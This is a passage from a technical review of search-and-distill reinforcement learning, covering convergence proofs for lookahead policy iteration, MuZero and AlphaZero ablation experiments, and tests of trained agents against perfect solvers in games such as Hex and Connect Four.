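Policy iteration switches completely to the action the search recommends, whereas AlphaZero's search in effect penalizes departures from the network's prior. Protopapas and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead*, added a similar penalty to $h$-step policy iteration. They proved that the error can still shrink by a factor of $\gamma^h$ per round, apart from a small extra term, if the penalty is small enough in every round. The limit on the penalty depends on how far the current policy is from the one the search recommends, and it becomes stricter over the rounds. AlphaZero doesn't make this adjustment, because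 it uses the same number of simulations throughout training.

In tests on DeepSea, a standard exploration problem, with a 64-by-64 grid, deeper lookahead needed fewer rounds and usually less total computing time. With $h = 100$, the algorithm finished in one round. In a harder environment, however, intermediate depths did best.

Moving a policy only partway towards a deep search's recommendation can also make the policy worse. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a tightrope. In a simplified version, a walker can stay on the ground, for a reward of 0, or step onto the rope. Once on the rope, the walker gets a reward of 1 for walking on, while hesitating leads to a fall and a reward of −1. The current policy stays on the ground and would hesitate if it were on the rope. A two-step search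 finds the better plan of stepping on and walking.

Suppose training moves the policy a tenth of the way towards that plan. The walker then sometimes steps onto the rope, but once there it hesitates nine times out of ten, for an average of −0.8 per attempt. The new policy is worse than the old one, and stepping onto the rope becomes worthwhile only after seven such rounds. A one-step search avoids this problem. Because the rope is worth −1 under the old policy, the search at first changes only what the walker does on the rope. It adds the step onto the rope in a later round, once that step has become worthwhile.

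Efroni and colleagues proved that moving a policy any fraction of the way toward its one-step lookahead improvement never makes the policy worse. With two or more steps of lookahead, only switching completely to the improved policy guarantees an improvement in every problem. Gradually distilling a deep search can therefore make a policy worse for a while, even when the search and the values are both perfect.

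### Old values at the leaves

Computing a policy's exact value in every state is too expensive in large problems. A common shortcut is to follow the new policy for $m$ steps, add up the rewards, and use the old estimate for the state it reaches. With one-step lookahead, this shortcut still shrinks the error every round. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, found that with deeper lookahead it can make the error grow. Their counterexample has four states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $h = 5$ and $m = 1$, it looks like this:

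| State | Choices | Optimal value | Initial estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to B for a reward of 4.90, or to D for 1 | 100 | 0 |
| B | stay for 0, or go to C for 0 | 0 | −100 |
| C | stay for 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | stay for 1 | 100 | 0 |

The best choice in A is to go to D and collect 1 per step forever. The largest error in the initial estimates is 100.

1. From A, the search looks five steps ahead. Going to D and staying there earns 1 + 0.99 + … = 4.90, and the estimate for D at the end adds nothing.
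2. Going to B earns 4.90 at once. The search sees that it can then move on to C, which avoids the estimate of −100, so this plan is also worth 4.90.
3. The search breaks the tie in favour of B. (A slightly higher reward for going to B would remove the need for a tie.)
4. The update follows the new policy for one step and then uses the old estimate for B. The new estimate for A is 4.90 + 0.99 × (−100) = −94.1.

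The error in A has grown from 100 to 194.1, a factor of $\gamma^m + \gamma^h = 1.941$, which Efroni and colleagues proved is the worst case. The search found that B is worth 0 and selected B for that reason, but the update used the old estimate of −100 instead.

They repair the method by using values that the search has already computed, which takes almost no extra computation. In the example, the search's value for B is 0, so the new estimate for A is 4.90 and the error is 95.1. The error has been multiplied by exactly $\gamma^h$, and the team proved that the repaired method shrinks it by at least that much per round for any $m$, given a suitable starting table.

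A factor above 1 doesn't mean that the unrepaired method diverges. In the example's next round, the estimate for D has risen to 1, the search from A selects D, and the largest error drops to 98. Efroni and colleagues did not prove that the method can fail permanently, and it converged in their noise-free tests on small grid worlds. But it needed up to about ten times as many simulator calls as the repaired version. The gap narrowed as $m$ grew, which is consistent with the formula, because the $\gamma^m$ term approaches zero.

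The problem is therefore most serious for systems that bootstrap after a few steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 5$, the worst-case factor falls below 1 only when $m$ reaches 301. AlphaZero avoids the problem because its value targets are final game results. Efroni and colleagues still suggest that AlphaGo Zero could be improved by training on the values its search computes. They point out that TDLeaf, a 1999 method, did this in chess and outperformed a version that didn't train on search values.

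### How errors set a floor

With perfect arithmetic, the error shrinks towards zero. Real loops make new errors in every round. Efroni and colleagues allow for two kinds in their repaired method. Each value update may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ in any state, and the action that the search picks may be up to $\delta$ worse than the best $h$-step plan. After many rounds, the policy's distance from the optimum is at most

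$$\frac{2\gamma^h \varepsilon + \delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)}.$$

The denominator reflects two ways errors build up. A policy that loses $\delta$ at every step loses $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is 100 times $\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. A fraction $\gamma^h$ of each round's error also carries over to the next round, and summing these errors gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma^h)$.

The table below shows the result when $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 100. Each of the last two columns includes only one kind of error, of size 0.01.

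| Lookahead $h$ | Rounds to remove 99% of the initial error | Floor from value errors | Floor from search errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 198 | 100 |
| 5 | 92 | 38.8 | 20.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

With one-step lookahead, an error of one ten-thousandth of the maximum value makes the guarantee worthless, because the bound on the loss is then at least 100, the most that any policy can lose. With five steps, the bound still allows a loss of nearly 40%. These bounds assume the worst case, in which every error is in the most harmful direction, and typical results should be much better. Only more accurate values, better searches or deeper lookahead can lower the bounds, however many rounds are run.

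Longer lookahead makes errors in the learned values almost irrelevant, since the search discounts them by $\gamma^h$. Errors in the search itself still add at least $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to the error bound, and $\delta$ may rise with $h$ because deeper searches are harder to carry out in practice. For planners such as TD-MPC, which also learn a model of their environment, the bound needs another term for the model's errors.

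The formula assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays bounded from round to round. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) shows that this assumption can fail when a simple function replaces the table. Its example has two states, and from each one the player can stay or move to the other. State 1 gives a higher reward, so the best policy always chooses it. The value function has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and assigns $\theta$ to state 1 and $2\theta$ to state 2.

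Any positive $\theta$ makes state 2 look better, so a one-step search always goes there. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 100 and $m$ is 1. Leaving out the rewards, the training target is 0.99 × 200 = 198 in both states. The function always gives one state twice the value of the other, so it can't match both targets, and the least-squares fit is $\theta = 118.8$. This raises the next round's targets, so $\theta$ grows by at least 18.8% per round without limit, while the policy stays in the worse state.

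The growth factor in this example is $1.2\gamma^{m+h-1}$, so it drops below 1 when $m+h$ is at least 20. For value functions that are weighted sums of fixed features, Winnicki and colleagues proved that enough lookahead and rollout together always prevent this kind of blow-up. The policy's gap from the optimum then settles at or below a floor that depends on how well the features can represent the true values. Longer lookahead exponentially shrinks every part of this floor except, again, the part due to search errors. Neural networks are not weighted sums of fixed features. Some theory treats very wide ones as approximately so, but Winnicki and colleagues say that making this connection precise needs more work.

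### Two players

Policy iteration works in single-player problems because each improvement step is a maximization, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. In a two-player game, the improvement step changes both players' policies at once, one to raise the value and the other to lower it. When the two new policies play each other, the value may move in either direction, so the single-player proof no longer holds.

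Naive policy iteration, the simplest extension of policy iteration to games, dates from 1969. In each round, both players choose their best moves according to the current values, and the next values come from playing the two new policies against each other. A counterexample from 1978 showed that this doesn't always converge. An older method always converges, but in each round it has to fix one player's policy and compute the opponent's best reply, which means solving a whole single-player problem. Self-play resembles the naive version because its value targets come from games between two copies of the current player.

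Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved that lookahead restores convergence. Their algorithm is naive policy iteration with an $h$-step search for both sides, and it backs up the values that the search computed. It converges to optimal play for both players if

$$\gamma^{h-1} + 2(1+\gamma^m)\frac{\gamma^{h-1}}{1-\gamma} < 1.$$

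The result covers games with simultaneous moves, including turn-based games as a special case. It requires a very long lookahead: $h$ must be at least 529 to 597 at $\gamma = 0.99$, depending on $m$, and at least 30 to 36 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An exact search of 529 steps would by itself reduce the error to less than 0.5% of its initial value, so the theorem provides little evidence about whether the gains from weak searches accumulate. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so shorter searches may also work.

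Game-playing programs are better off than this suggests, for two reasons. Value iteration, which has no separate evaluation step, converges in these games with one-step lookahead. Naive policy iteration also eventually reaches the optimum in a game that has to end, if each round evaluates every position exactly. The counting argument for Connect Four applies again, because once all positions with $k$ moves left have correct values, the next round chooses correctly in positions with $k+1$ moves left. The failures therefore require either a game that can go on indefinitely or a method that skips positions. Board games mostly rule out indefinite play, but every large program skips positions.

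### Tree search with a limited number of simulations

The results so far treat the search as a single operation with some error $\delta$. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, worked out how large the error is for an actual tree search. They studied a version with a fixed depth $h$ that uses a learned value function at its leaves. If the learned values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_0$, the average value that the search returns after $n$ simulations differs from the optimal value by at most

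$$\gamma^h \varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}).$$

The first term is the familiar contraction. The second is the error from sampling sequences instead of checking every one, and making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many simulations. The $O$ hides a constant that depends on the problem and the search depth, so the formula doesn't give the number of simulations needed for chess.

A 2006 analysis claimed that this kind of search converges, but Shah and colleagues found its proof incomplete. The search keeps changing its choices lower in the tree as it learns, so the results that reach the top are not independent samples, and bad runs, though rare, are more common than the old proof assumed. The new proof uses a larger exploration bonus to compensate. AlphaGo Zero's bonus has a similar form but isn't the one in the theorem.

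The team then analysed a complete loop. Each round picks random states from the whole state space, runs a tree search from each, and fits a new value function by averaging the search results of nearby states. They proved, without assuming that the search is accurate, that the loop gets within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the optimal values in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$.

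If $d$ numbers describe a state, the loop needs roughly $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ samples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much data when $d$ is 10, and about $2 \times 10^{31}$ times as much when $d$ is 100. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, because every method needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ samples on the hardest problems of this type. The only structure the theorem assumes is that similar states have similar values. Loops that succeed on far larger problems must exploit some further regularity that their networks can learn.

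*On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to two-player games, using a loop modelled on AlphaGo Zero. It divides the loop into three parts and states what each must do for the loop to reach optimal play. Exploration has to visit enough representative states. The search has to return a value and a policy closer to the optimum than the ones it started from. The learner has to carry those improvements over to states the loop didn't visit. The paper proves that random exploration, tree search and nearest-neighbour averaging meet these conditions, and that the loop needs the same number of samples as before, about $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$. Nobody has shown that AlphaZero's network meets the condition on the learner.

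### Assumptions that real systems break

Protopapas and Barakat wrote in 2024 that they knew of no convergence guarantee for AlphaZero itself. The proofs rely on conditions that large systems don't satisfy, including coverage of every state.

Self-play learns only from positions that its own games reach. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning With Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*, studied a single-player loop with this limitation, in which each round updates only the states along one sampled trajectory. They proved that the loop converges to the optimum if the search looks far enough ahead and every state has some chance of being the starting state. The required lookahead is at least 529 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, the same as in their result for games.

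AlphaZero starts every game from the same position. Its random noise can give any legal move some chance, but a position that takes ten unusual moves to reach, each with a probability of 1%, would come up about once in $10^{20}$ games, and AlphaZero trained on only 44 million. Training effectively never reaches such positions, and no theorem limits how badly AlphaZero might play there.

The error bounds also depend on the largest error in any state, while training reduces the average error over the positions in the data. A network can be accurate to within 0.01 on average and still mistake a lost position for a won one. A single mistake of that size makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything. Efroni and colleagues also give bounds based on average errors, but these multiply the error by a coefficient that compares how often a policy might visit each state with how often the state appears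 in the training data. The coefficient can be infinite if the data leave out some states.

Finally, most of the theorems require a search that nearly solves its short lookahead problem. In a chess position with 35 legal moves on each side, an exact two-move lookahead must check 1,225 sequences, more than AlphaZero's 800 simulations. AlphaZero looks much deeper than two moves along some lines, but only because it uses its prior to skip most of the others. If the best reply is on a line it skipped, $\delta$ in that position can be as large as the difference between winning and losing.

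## Experiments that shrink or remove the search

Experiments can help determine how much of a real program's strength comes from its searches, which the proofs can't establish. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or weaken one part of a system, train it again and compare the results. In a search-and-distill loop, search produces the targets that the network learns from, chooses the moves played during training, and chooses moves after training. If the network absorbs what the searches find, removing search from training should weaken the program much more than removing it afterwards.

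### Expert iteration against policy gradients in Hex

In an early comparison, Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration against REINFORCE on 9×9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient algorithm that plays games without lookahead and makes moves more likely if they led to wins. Both methods started from the same network, which had learned by copying a plain Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. That network already played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

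From there, expert iteration produced stronger networks faster than REINFORCE, with little variation across five training runs. REINFORCE credits every move in a game with the final result, so a good move in a lost game counts as a bad one. A search compares alternatives in the same position and considers several replies to each. The team measured training time in network evaluations, including those made during the searches. This somewhat favors expert iteration because it leaves out the searches' random playouts.

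The size of the rounds mattered too. One version of expert iteration ran three large rounds, each with 243,000 new expert moves. Another retrained after every 24,300 moves, keeping the most recent 243,000 as training data, and did substantially better. More frequent retraining lets the search benefit sooner from each improvement in the network.

In a longer run, later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier networks playing with a 10,000-simulation search, which is direct evidence that gains accumulate. The network also improved the search. Adding the starting network to the plain tree search produced a player that won 97% of its games against the plain version, while doubling the plain version's simulations won only 56%. These gains are about 600 and 42 Elo points, so adding the network matched about 14 doublings, if each doubling kept adding the same amount.

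The finished program, still using 10,000 simulations, won 59.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, even when MoHex used 100,000. The training curves had not levelled off, and a later version of MoHex was about 250 points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board, so these results give little indication of how far the program was from perfect play. They also compare a large search with none, so they do not show how small a useful search can be.

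### What the distillation gap measures

AlphaGo Zero's network was 2,130 Elo points weaker without search than with five seconds of search per move. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) cites this gap as a hint that better network training can't easily replace search. But the size of the gap depends on how much search the network is given in the comparison.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates how much search adds to the strength of KataGo, a Go program trained with a similar loop. It rates the network without search at about 2,738 on a scale for human professionals, the level of a weak professional. Searching with eight simulations per move adds roughly 325 points, and each doubling from 8 to 512 simulations adds about 240 more. At 512 simulations the rating is about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player. The high ratings are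 extrapolated from games between KataGo networks, assuming that rating differences in those games carry over to the human scale.

The same measurements covered KataGo networks of different strengths. Each network's rating rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of simulations, and the lines were nearly parallel, so a stronger network gained about as much from a given amount of search as a weaker one. The distillation gap can therefore stay the same size while the network and the full program both improve by hundreds of rating points, and a wide gap doesn't mean distillation has failed.

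A wide gap may still mean that the network can't store what the search finds, but we can't tell from the rating difference alone. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a case in which AlphaZero reached optimal performance with search, so no further progress was possible, but did considerably worse when it drew its moves directly from the policy network. Another training method, VISA-VIS, also reached optimal performance with search and ended with a much stronger network. Because the two programs were equally good with search, the difference in their distillation gaps came from how they trained their networks. Part of AlphaZero's drop may come from drawing moves at random from the policy, which sometimes selects a move to which the network gives a low probability.

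### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's searches use the exact rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

MuZero's representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero runs almost the same tree search as AlphaZero, but uses $g$ to get from one state to the next. It checks whether moves are legal only at the top of the tree, and the search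 can continue past the end of a game.

To train these functions, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, starts from one real state and feeds the model the next five actions that the agent actually took. At each step it compares the predictions with three targets. The reward target is the reward received, and the policy target is the distribution of visits from the search at that step. In board games the value target is the final result. In Atari video games, where an episode can last half an hour, it is

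$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n},$$

where $u$ is the observed reward and $\nu_{t+n}$ is the value that the search computed $n$ steps later. This is bootstrapping, but from a value that a search has already refined, much as Efroni and colleagues recommend.

MuZero's model learns only to predict rewards, values and policies along sequences of actions that the agent actually took, so its hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real board or screen. With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. With 50 simulations, it set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games.

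Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version without search on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from rewards and its own later estimates. With the same network size and amount of training, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. As in Hex, search helped, but removing it changed both the training targets and how the agent chose its actions.

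### Separating the uses of search

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these effects. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks:

- two Atari games, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Hero*
- *Minipacman*, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which a wrong push can be irreversible
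- 9×9 Go
- three simulated control tasks: swinging up and balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand

Each variant had ten training runs per task. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

| Variant | Search behind the training targets | Moves during training | Moves after training | Median score |
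|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | one step | network | network | 46.7% |
| Targets only | full | network | network | 68.5% |
| Data only | one step | full search | network | 66.7% |
| Targets and data | full | full search | network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | full | full search | full search | 100% |

Compared with the one-step variant, training on targets from a deeper search added 22 points, playing the deeper search's moves to collect data added 20, and doing both added 44, so the benefits seem largely separate. The targets give the network better moves to learn in the states it has seen. Playing the search's moves takes the agent to states that a weaker player would seldom reach, and the network learns from those as well.

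Cheetah, Sokoban and Go benefited more from better targets, and the other five tasks from better data. *Hero* and *Minipacman* did best in the data-only variant, so full search targets seem to have made the network worse on those two.

Removing search after training lowered performance by about 10 points in the median, so most of the benefit of search was already in the network, which is the goal of distillation. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go, where search at test time gave strong gains. The Go result agrees with the wide gaps between play with and without search in AlphaGo Zero and KataGo.

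Even the one-step variant is a search-and-distill loop, because it uses the model to compare actions one step ahead and trains the network on the result. Its 46.7% therefore comes from a very weak search rather than no search.

These percentages are relative to full MuZero's performance, so they don't measure distance from the optimum. A variant that matches full MuZero is nearly perfect in Sokoban, where full MuZero solved 97% of the puzzles. It could still be far from perfect in 9×9 Go, where full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur. The table also wouldn't reveal a weakness that all the variants share.

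All the variants were also trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison can't distinguish slower learning from a lower limit on performance. With exact tables, one-step lookahead needs more rounds but still reaches the optimum, so longer training might remove some of the one-step variant's deficit.

### How small the training search can be

Hamrick and colleagues next varied the search used during training and tested the resulting networks without search. Limiting the tree to a depth of one, two, three or five steps, with the same number of simulations, made little difference in most tasks. Deep trees hurt performance in *Minipacman*. Greater depth helped in *Ms. Pac-Man*, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, but a depth of two was enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go.

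Agents with a depth limit of one generally did better than the one-step variant in the table, although both looked only one step ahead for their targets. The depth-limited agents also used search to choose their training moves and trained their models over five steps instead of one. A shallow search can therefore be more useful when the agent also uses it to choose moves.

The good results at depth two support the idea that gains from short lookahead accumulate over training, since a two-step search in Go depends almost entirely on values learned in earlier rounds. But the "reasonable" performance in Go is relative to an agent that is far from perfect.

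The number of simulations had a strong effect in every task. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, two per move were enough to learn well. The team used an exponential policy target instead of visit counts for these tests. Schrittwieser and colleagues used visit counts in their own *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment. MuZero still learned an effective policy with six simulations per move, fewer than the eight available actions, but it improved much faster with more simulations. Danihelka and colleagues' success with two simulations suggests that the minimum depends partly on how a program uses its simulations.

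Even during training, scores fell in many of the eight tasks when the search budget became too large. This would not happen with an exact search and correct values, so the decline suggests that larger searches were exploiting errors in the learned model or the value estimates.

### Adding search after training

Another experiment keeps the trained network fixed and varies the search at test time. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds and tested it with searches of up to 10 seconds. Its play kept improving as the search got longer, and it matched AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, at every thinking time. In Atari, where the network already did well without search, the average score rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then declined a little.

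Hamrick and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven of their tasks, excluding Go. Full MuZero agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agents without search. With 625 simulations, far more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget. Scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban with more simulations but fell on Minipacman.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, repeated the test in five games, using new agents trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move. Larger searches kept improving play in 9×9 Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. In Pong, search size made no difference because the agent already achieved the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

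To find out why, Guei and colleagues trained another network to turn hidden states back into images. The images became blurrier as the model imagined more steps, especially in the Atari games, where small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout were hard to reconstruct. The value estimates also got worse with depth. In Go, some were too high and others too low, so averaging them over a path gave a much smaller error than using single values. In Pong, the errors mostly went in one direction, so averaging didn't reduce them, but they stayed within a limited range. Whether a larger search helps therefore depends partly on whether its errors cancel, and the same is true of running many training rounds.

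In *Pong*, a flat curve at test time means that the network is already optimal, but elsewhere it could mean that the model is too inaccurate for the search to find improvements. Hamrick and colleagues checked for this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator. Larger searches then improved the median score by only about 2 points over the baseline. The exception was *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also reveals information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

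A perfect model might add so little because the network was close to the optimum in those tasks, or because the value function and the prior were still steering the search wrongly. A further test showed that the value function, at least, had serious errors. When the team replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn and ignores the prior, performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, using five simulations to try each of the five actions once and then choosing the one with the highest estimated value did much worse than playing the network's own choice.

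The likely cause is that the value function is least reliable after actions the agent rarely takes, since its training data contain few examples of them. A breadth-first search examines all of these actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value, which may be the one the value function overestimates most. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* reports a related mismatch in AlphaZero, whose policy network could choose a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss.

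Search at test time can also make weaknesses in training look smaller than they are. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) tested a program that learns to solve formal planning problems, and removed parts of its training method, such as training on states from which no solution is possible. Most removals reduced performance moderately, and the loss was clearer when the learned policy acted alone than when it guided a search.

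### Where the learned model is accurate

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well MuZero's model predicts the results of different actions. The researchers trained agents on three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and the Atari game Breakout. In states the agents had reached, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole.

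The predictions were best for the sequences the agent was most likely to choose and steadily worse for less likely ones. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the agents became more consistent and so produced less varied data. Errors grew with the number of steps predicted, even for the agent's own behaviour.

The team then used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test there covered only five steps. If a model's estimates don't rank a much better policy higher, searching longer in that model won't find it.

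To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran tree searches with a uniform prior over actions. They also replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model, so the results depended on the model's accuracy. In Cart Pole, this search worked well when it used the real environment as the model, but much worse when it used the learned model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, the search with the learned model failed completely.

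Restoring the prior helped. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a large enough search with the learned model then beat the policy network alone, though by much less than a search with the real environment did. In Breakout, search with the learned model never beat the policy network. These tests leave out MuZero's value network, so they understate what the full system can gain from search. With the value network included, search substantially improved on the policy network alone throughout training.

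Besides saving simulations, the prior keeps MuZero's search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He et al. confirmed this in Cart Pole, where searches with the prior followed paths with smaller prediction errors than searches without it. The penalty for moving away from the prior slows improvement when values are correct, but it is a useful safeguard when they are wrong.

This limits what a single large search can add at the end of training. More simulations reduce the error from examining too few futures, but they can't correct a learned model that predicts those futures wrongly. Several rounds of small searches can improve the policy further than one large search with the same total computation, because each improved policy collects new data and the model can become accurate for that policy before the next round changes it again. AlphaZero avoids model error by searching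 with the exact rules of the game, although its value estimates can still be wrong in unfamiliar positions.

Hamrick and colleagues tested search in unfamiliar situations by training *Minipacman* agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and moving them to new ones. When the agents searched with the learned model, scores improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and fell sharply with larger searches. The gains were larger with the real simulator, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

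## Tests against perfect play in solved games

Solved games make it possible to test whether an agent is close to optimal. In these games, a program called a solver can work out the result of any position under perfect play by both sides. Running the solver on the position after each legal move identifies the moves that keep the best available result. Ablation experiments can't show whether an agent is close to optimal because they only compare it with other versions of itself. Elo ratings have a similar limit. They only compare players with one another, so a mistake that all the players share doesn't affect their ratings.

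No solver exists for full-length chess or Go, and no human or computer knows perfect play in their openings and middle games (University of Alberta slides, 2024). Late endgames are an exception. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used tables of perfect play to check the open-source program Leela Chess Zero in positions with three or four pieces. Tests of whole games have to use smaller games, such as Connect Four, Chomp, Nim and Hex on boards up to 9×9.

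### Perfect results and perfect moves

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, add a level called champion between superhuman and perfect play. A champion always gets the best possible result from the standard starting position. An expert plays perfectly, meaning it plays an optimal move in any position that legal play can reach. A champion doesn't need to be an expert, because its own good moves avoid the positions it would misplay.

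Their example comes from Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. Every remaining heap then has one counter, so later moves can't change the result. A program can become a champion at this game by memorizing that first move. To be an expert, it must also know the right move when the heap of two remains but some of the others are gone, which depends on whether the number of remaining one-counter heaps is odd or even.

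*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked AlphaZero's predictions for every legal position in noughts and crosses and showed that a program can play perfectly and still have inaccurate value estimates. A match against a solver tests only the moves played in it.

Solvers also differ in how strict a test they allow. The standard Connect Four solver reports how long a win or loss will take, so a test based on it can count a slow win as an error. MoHex, the usual solver for small Hex boards, reports only which player wins.

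### Hex boards up to 9×9

The best results for small searches come from Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length. Each search had 64 nodes in both training and testing. An empty 9×9 board has 81 legal moves, so a search there couldn't try every opening move.

Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of these models during training and rated them using about 700 million games. The best ones played 128 games against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and matched it on every board. On the 9×9 board, training an agent to within 50 Elo points of perfect play took a little under three hours on one graphics card. At that rating, an agent should score about 43% against a perfect player.

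These matches show that the agents were close to being champions, but they are weaker evidence on whether the agents were experts. With perfect play, the first player always wins at Hex, and each agent moved first in half of its games. An agent could therefore match the solver's score by winning every game in which it moved first, however badly it played when moving second. When the agent moved first, the solver was also in a lost position from the start. Boige and colleagues, who used MoHex's solver in their own tests, note that it plays arbitrarily when every move loses. If it did so in Jones's matches, it put up little resistance. Also, 128 games are too few to detect a difference much smaller than 50 Elo points.

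Even so, reaching this level with 64-node searches is strong evidence that small improvements accumulate. Jones also measured how the required training compute grows with board size. As training compute increases, an agent's rating stays near random play at first, then climbs steadily and levels off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much compute adds about 500 Elo points, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of their games. Each step up in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

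That same step multiplies the number of possible positions by roughly a hundred million, so the agents can't be learning positions one at a time, as exact value iteration does. Their networks must be applying what they learn in some positions to many others, which the convergence proofs do not guarantee. Still, if compute kept growing by a factor of seven per step, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 board, and MoHex could not check the result.

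Jones also varied the size of the search after training. On the 9×9 board, an agent given ten times as much training compute could play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search at test time. An agent that needed 480 nodes per move, for example, would then need only about 32. This trade-off continues down to a search of a single node. Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take more compute through training than through search, because training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise, while a search only has to improve one move.

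*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports similarly smooth progress in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with a rotating board. The agents used 300 simulations per move. Strength increased more slowly with compute than in Hex. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute, and the best network size for that compute, should score about 59%. The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, and a 10-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 48.6% against the solver.

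### Connect Four and Chomp, move by move

Kong and colleagues also trained AlphaZero on Connect Four, but used the solver to check each move. In 60 complete self-play games from three training runs, the program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time. Every game contained at least one error, and the first usually came within the first two moves.

The solver's best moves are the fastest wins and the slowest losses, so some of these errors did not affect the result. Kong and colleagues print one full game, in which 8 of the 39 moves are errors. Three only made a win slower or a loss faster. The other five changed the result under perfect play. The first of these was the opening move, in the second column from the right, which loses, whereas the centre column wins. The second player then made an error that turned the win into a draw, regained the win when the first player erred,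 reduced it to a draw again and finally made a losing move. In 56 positions that the team reached by random moves, the program matched the solver only 59% of the time.

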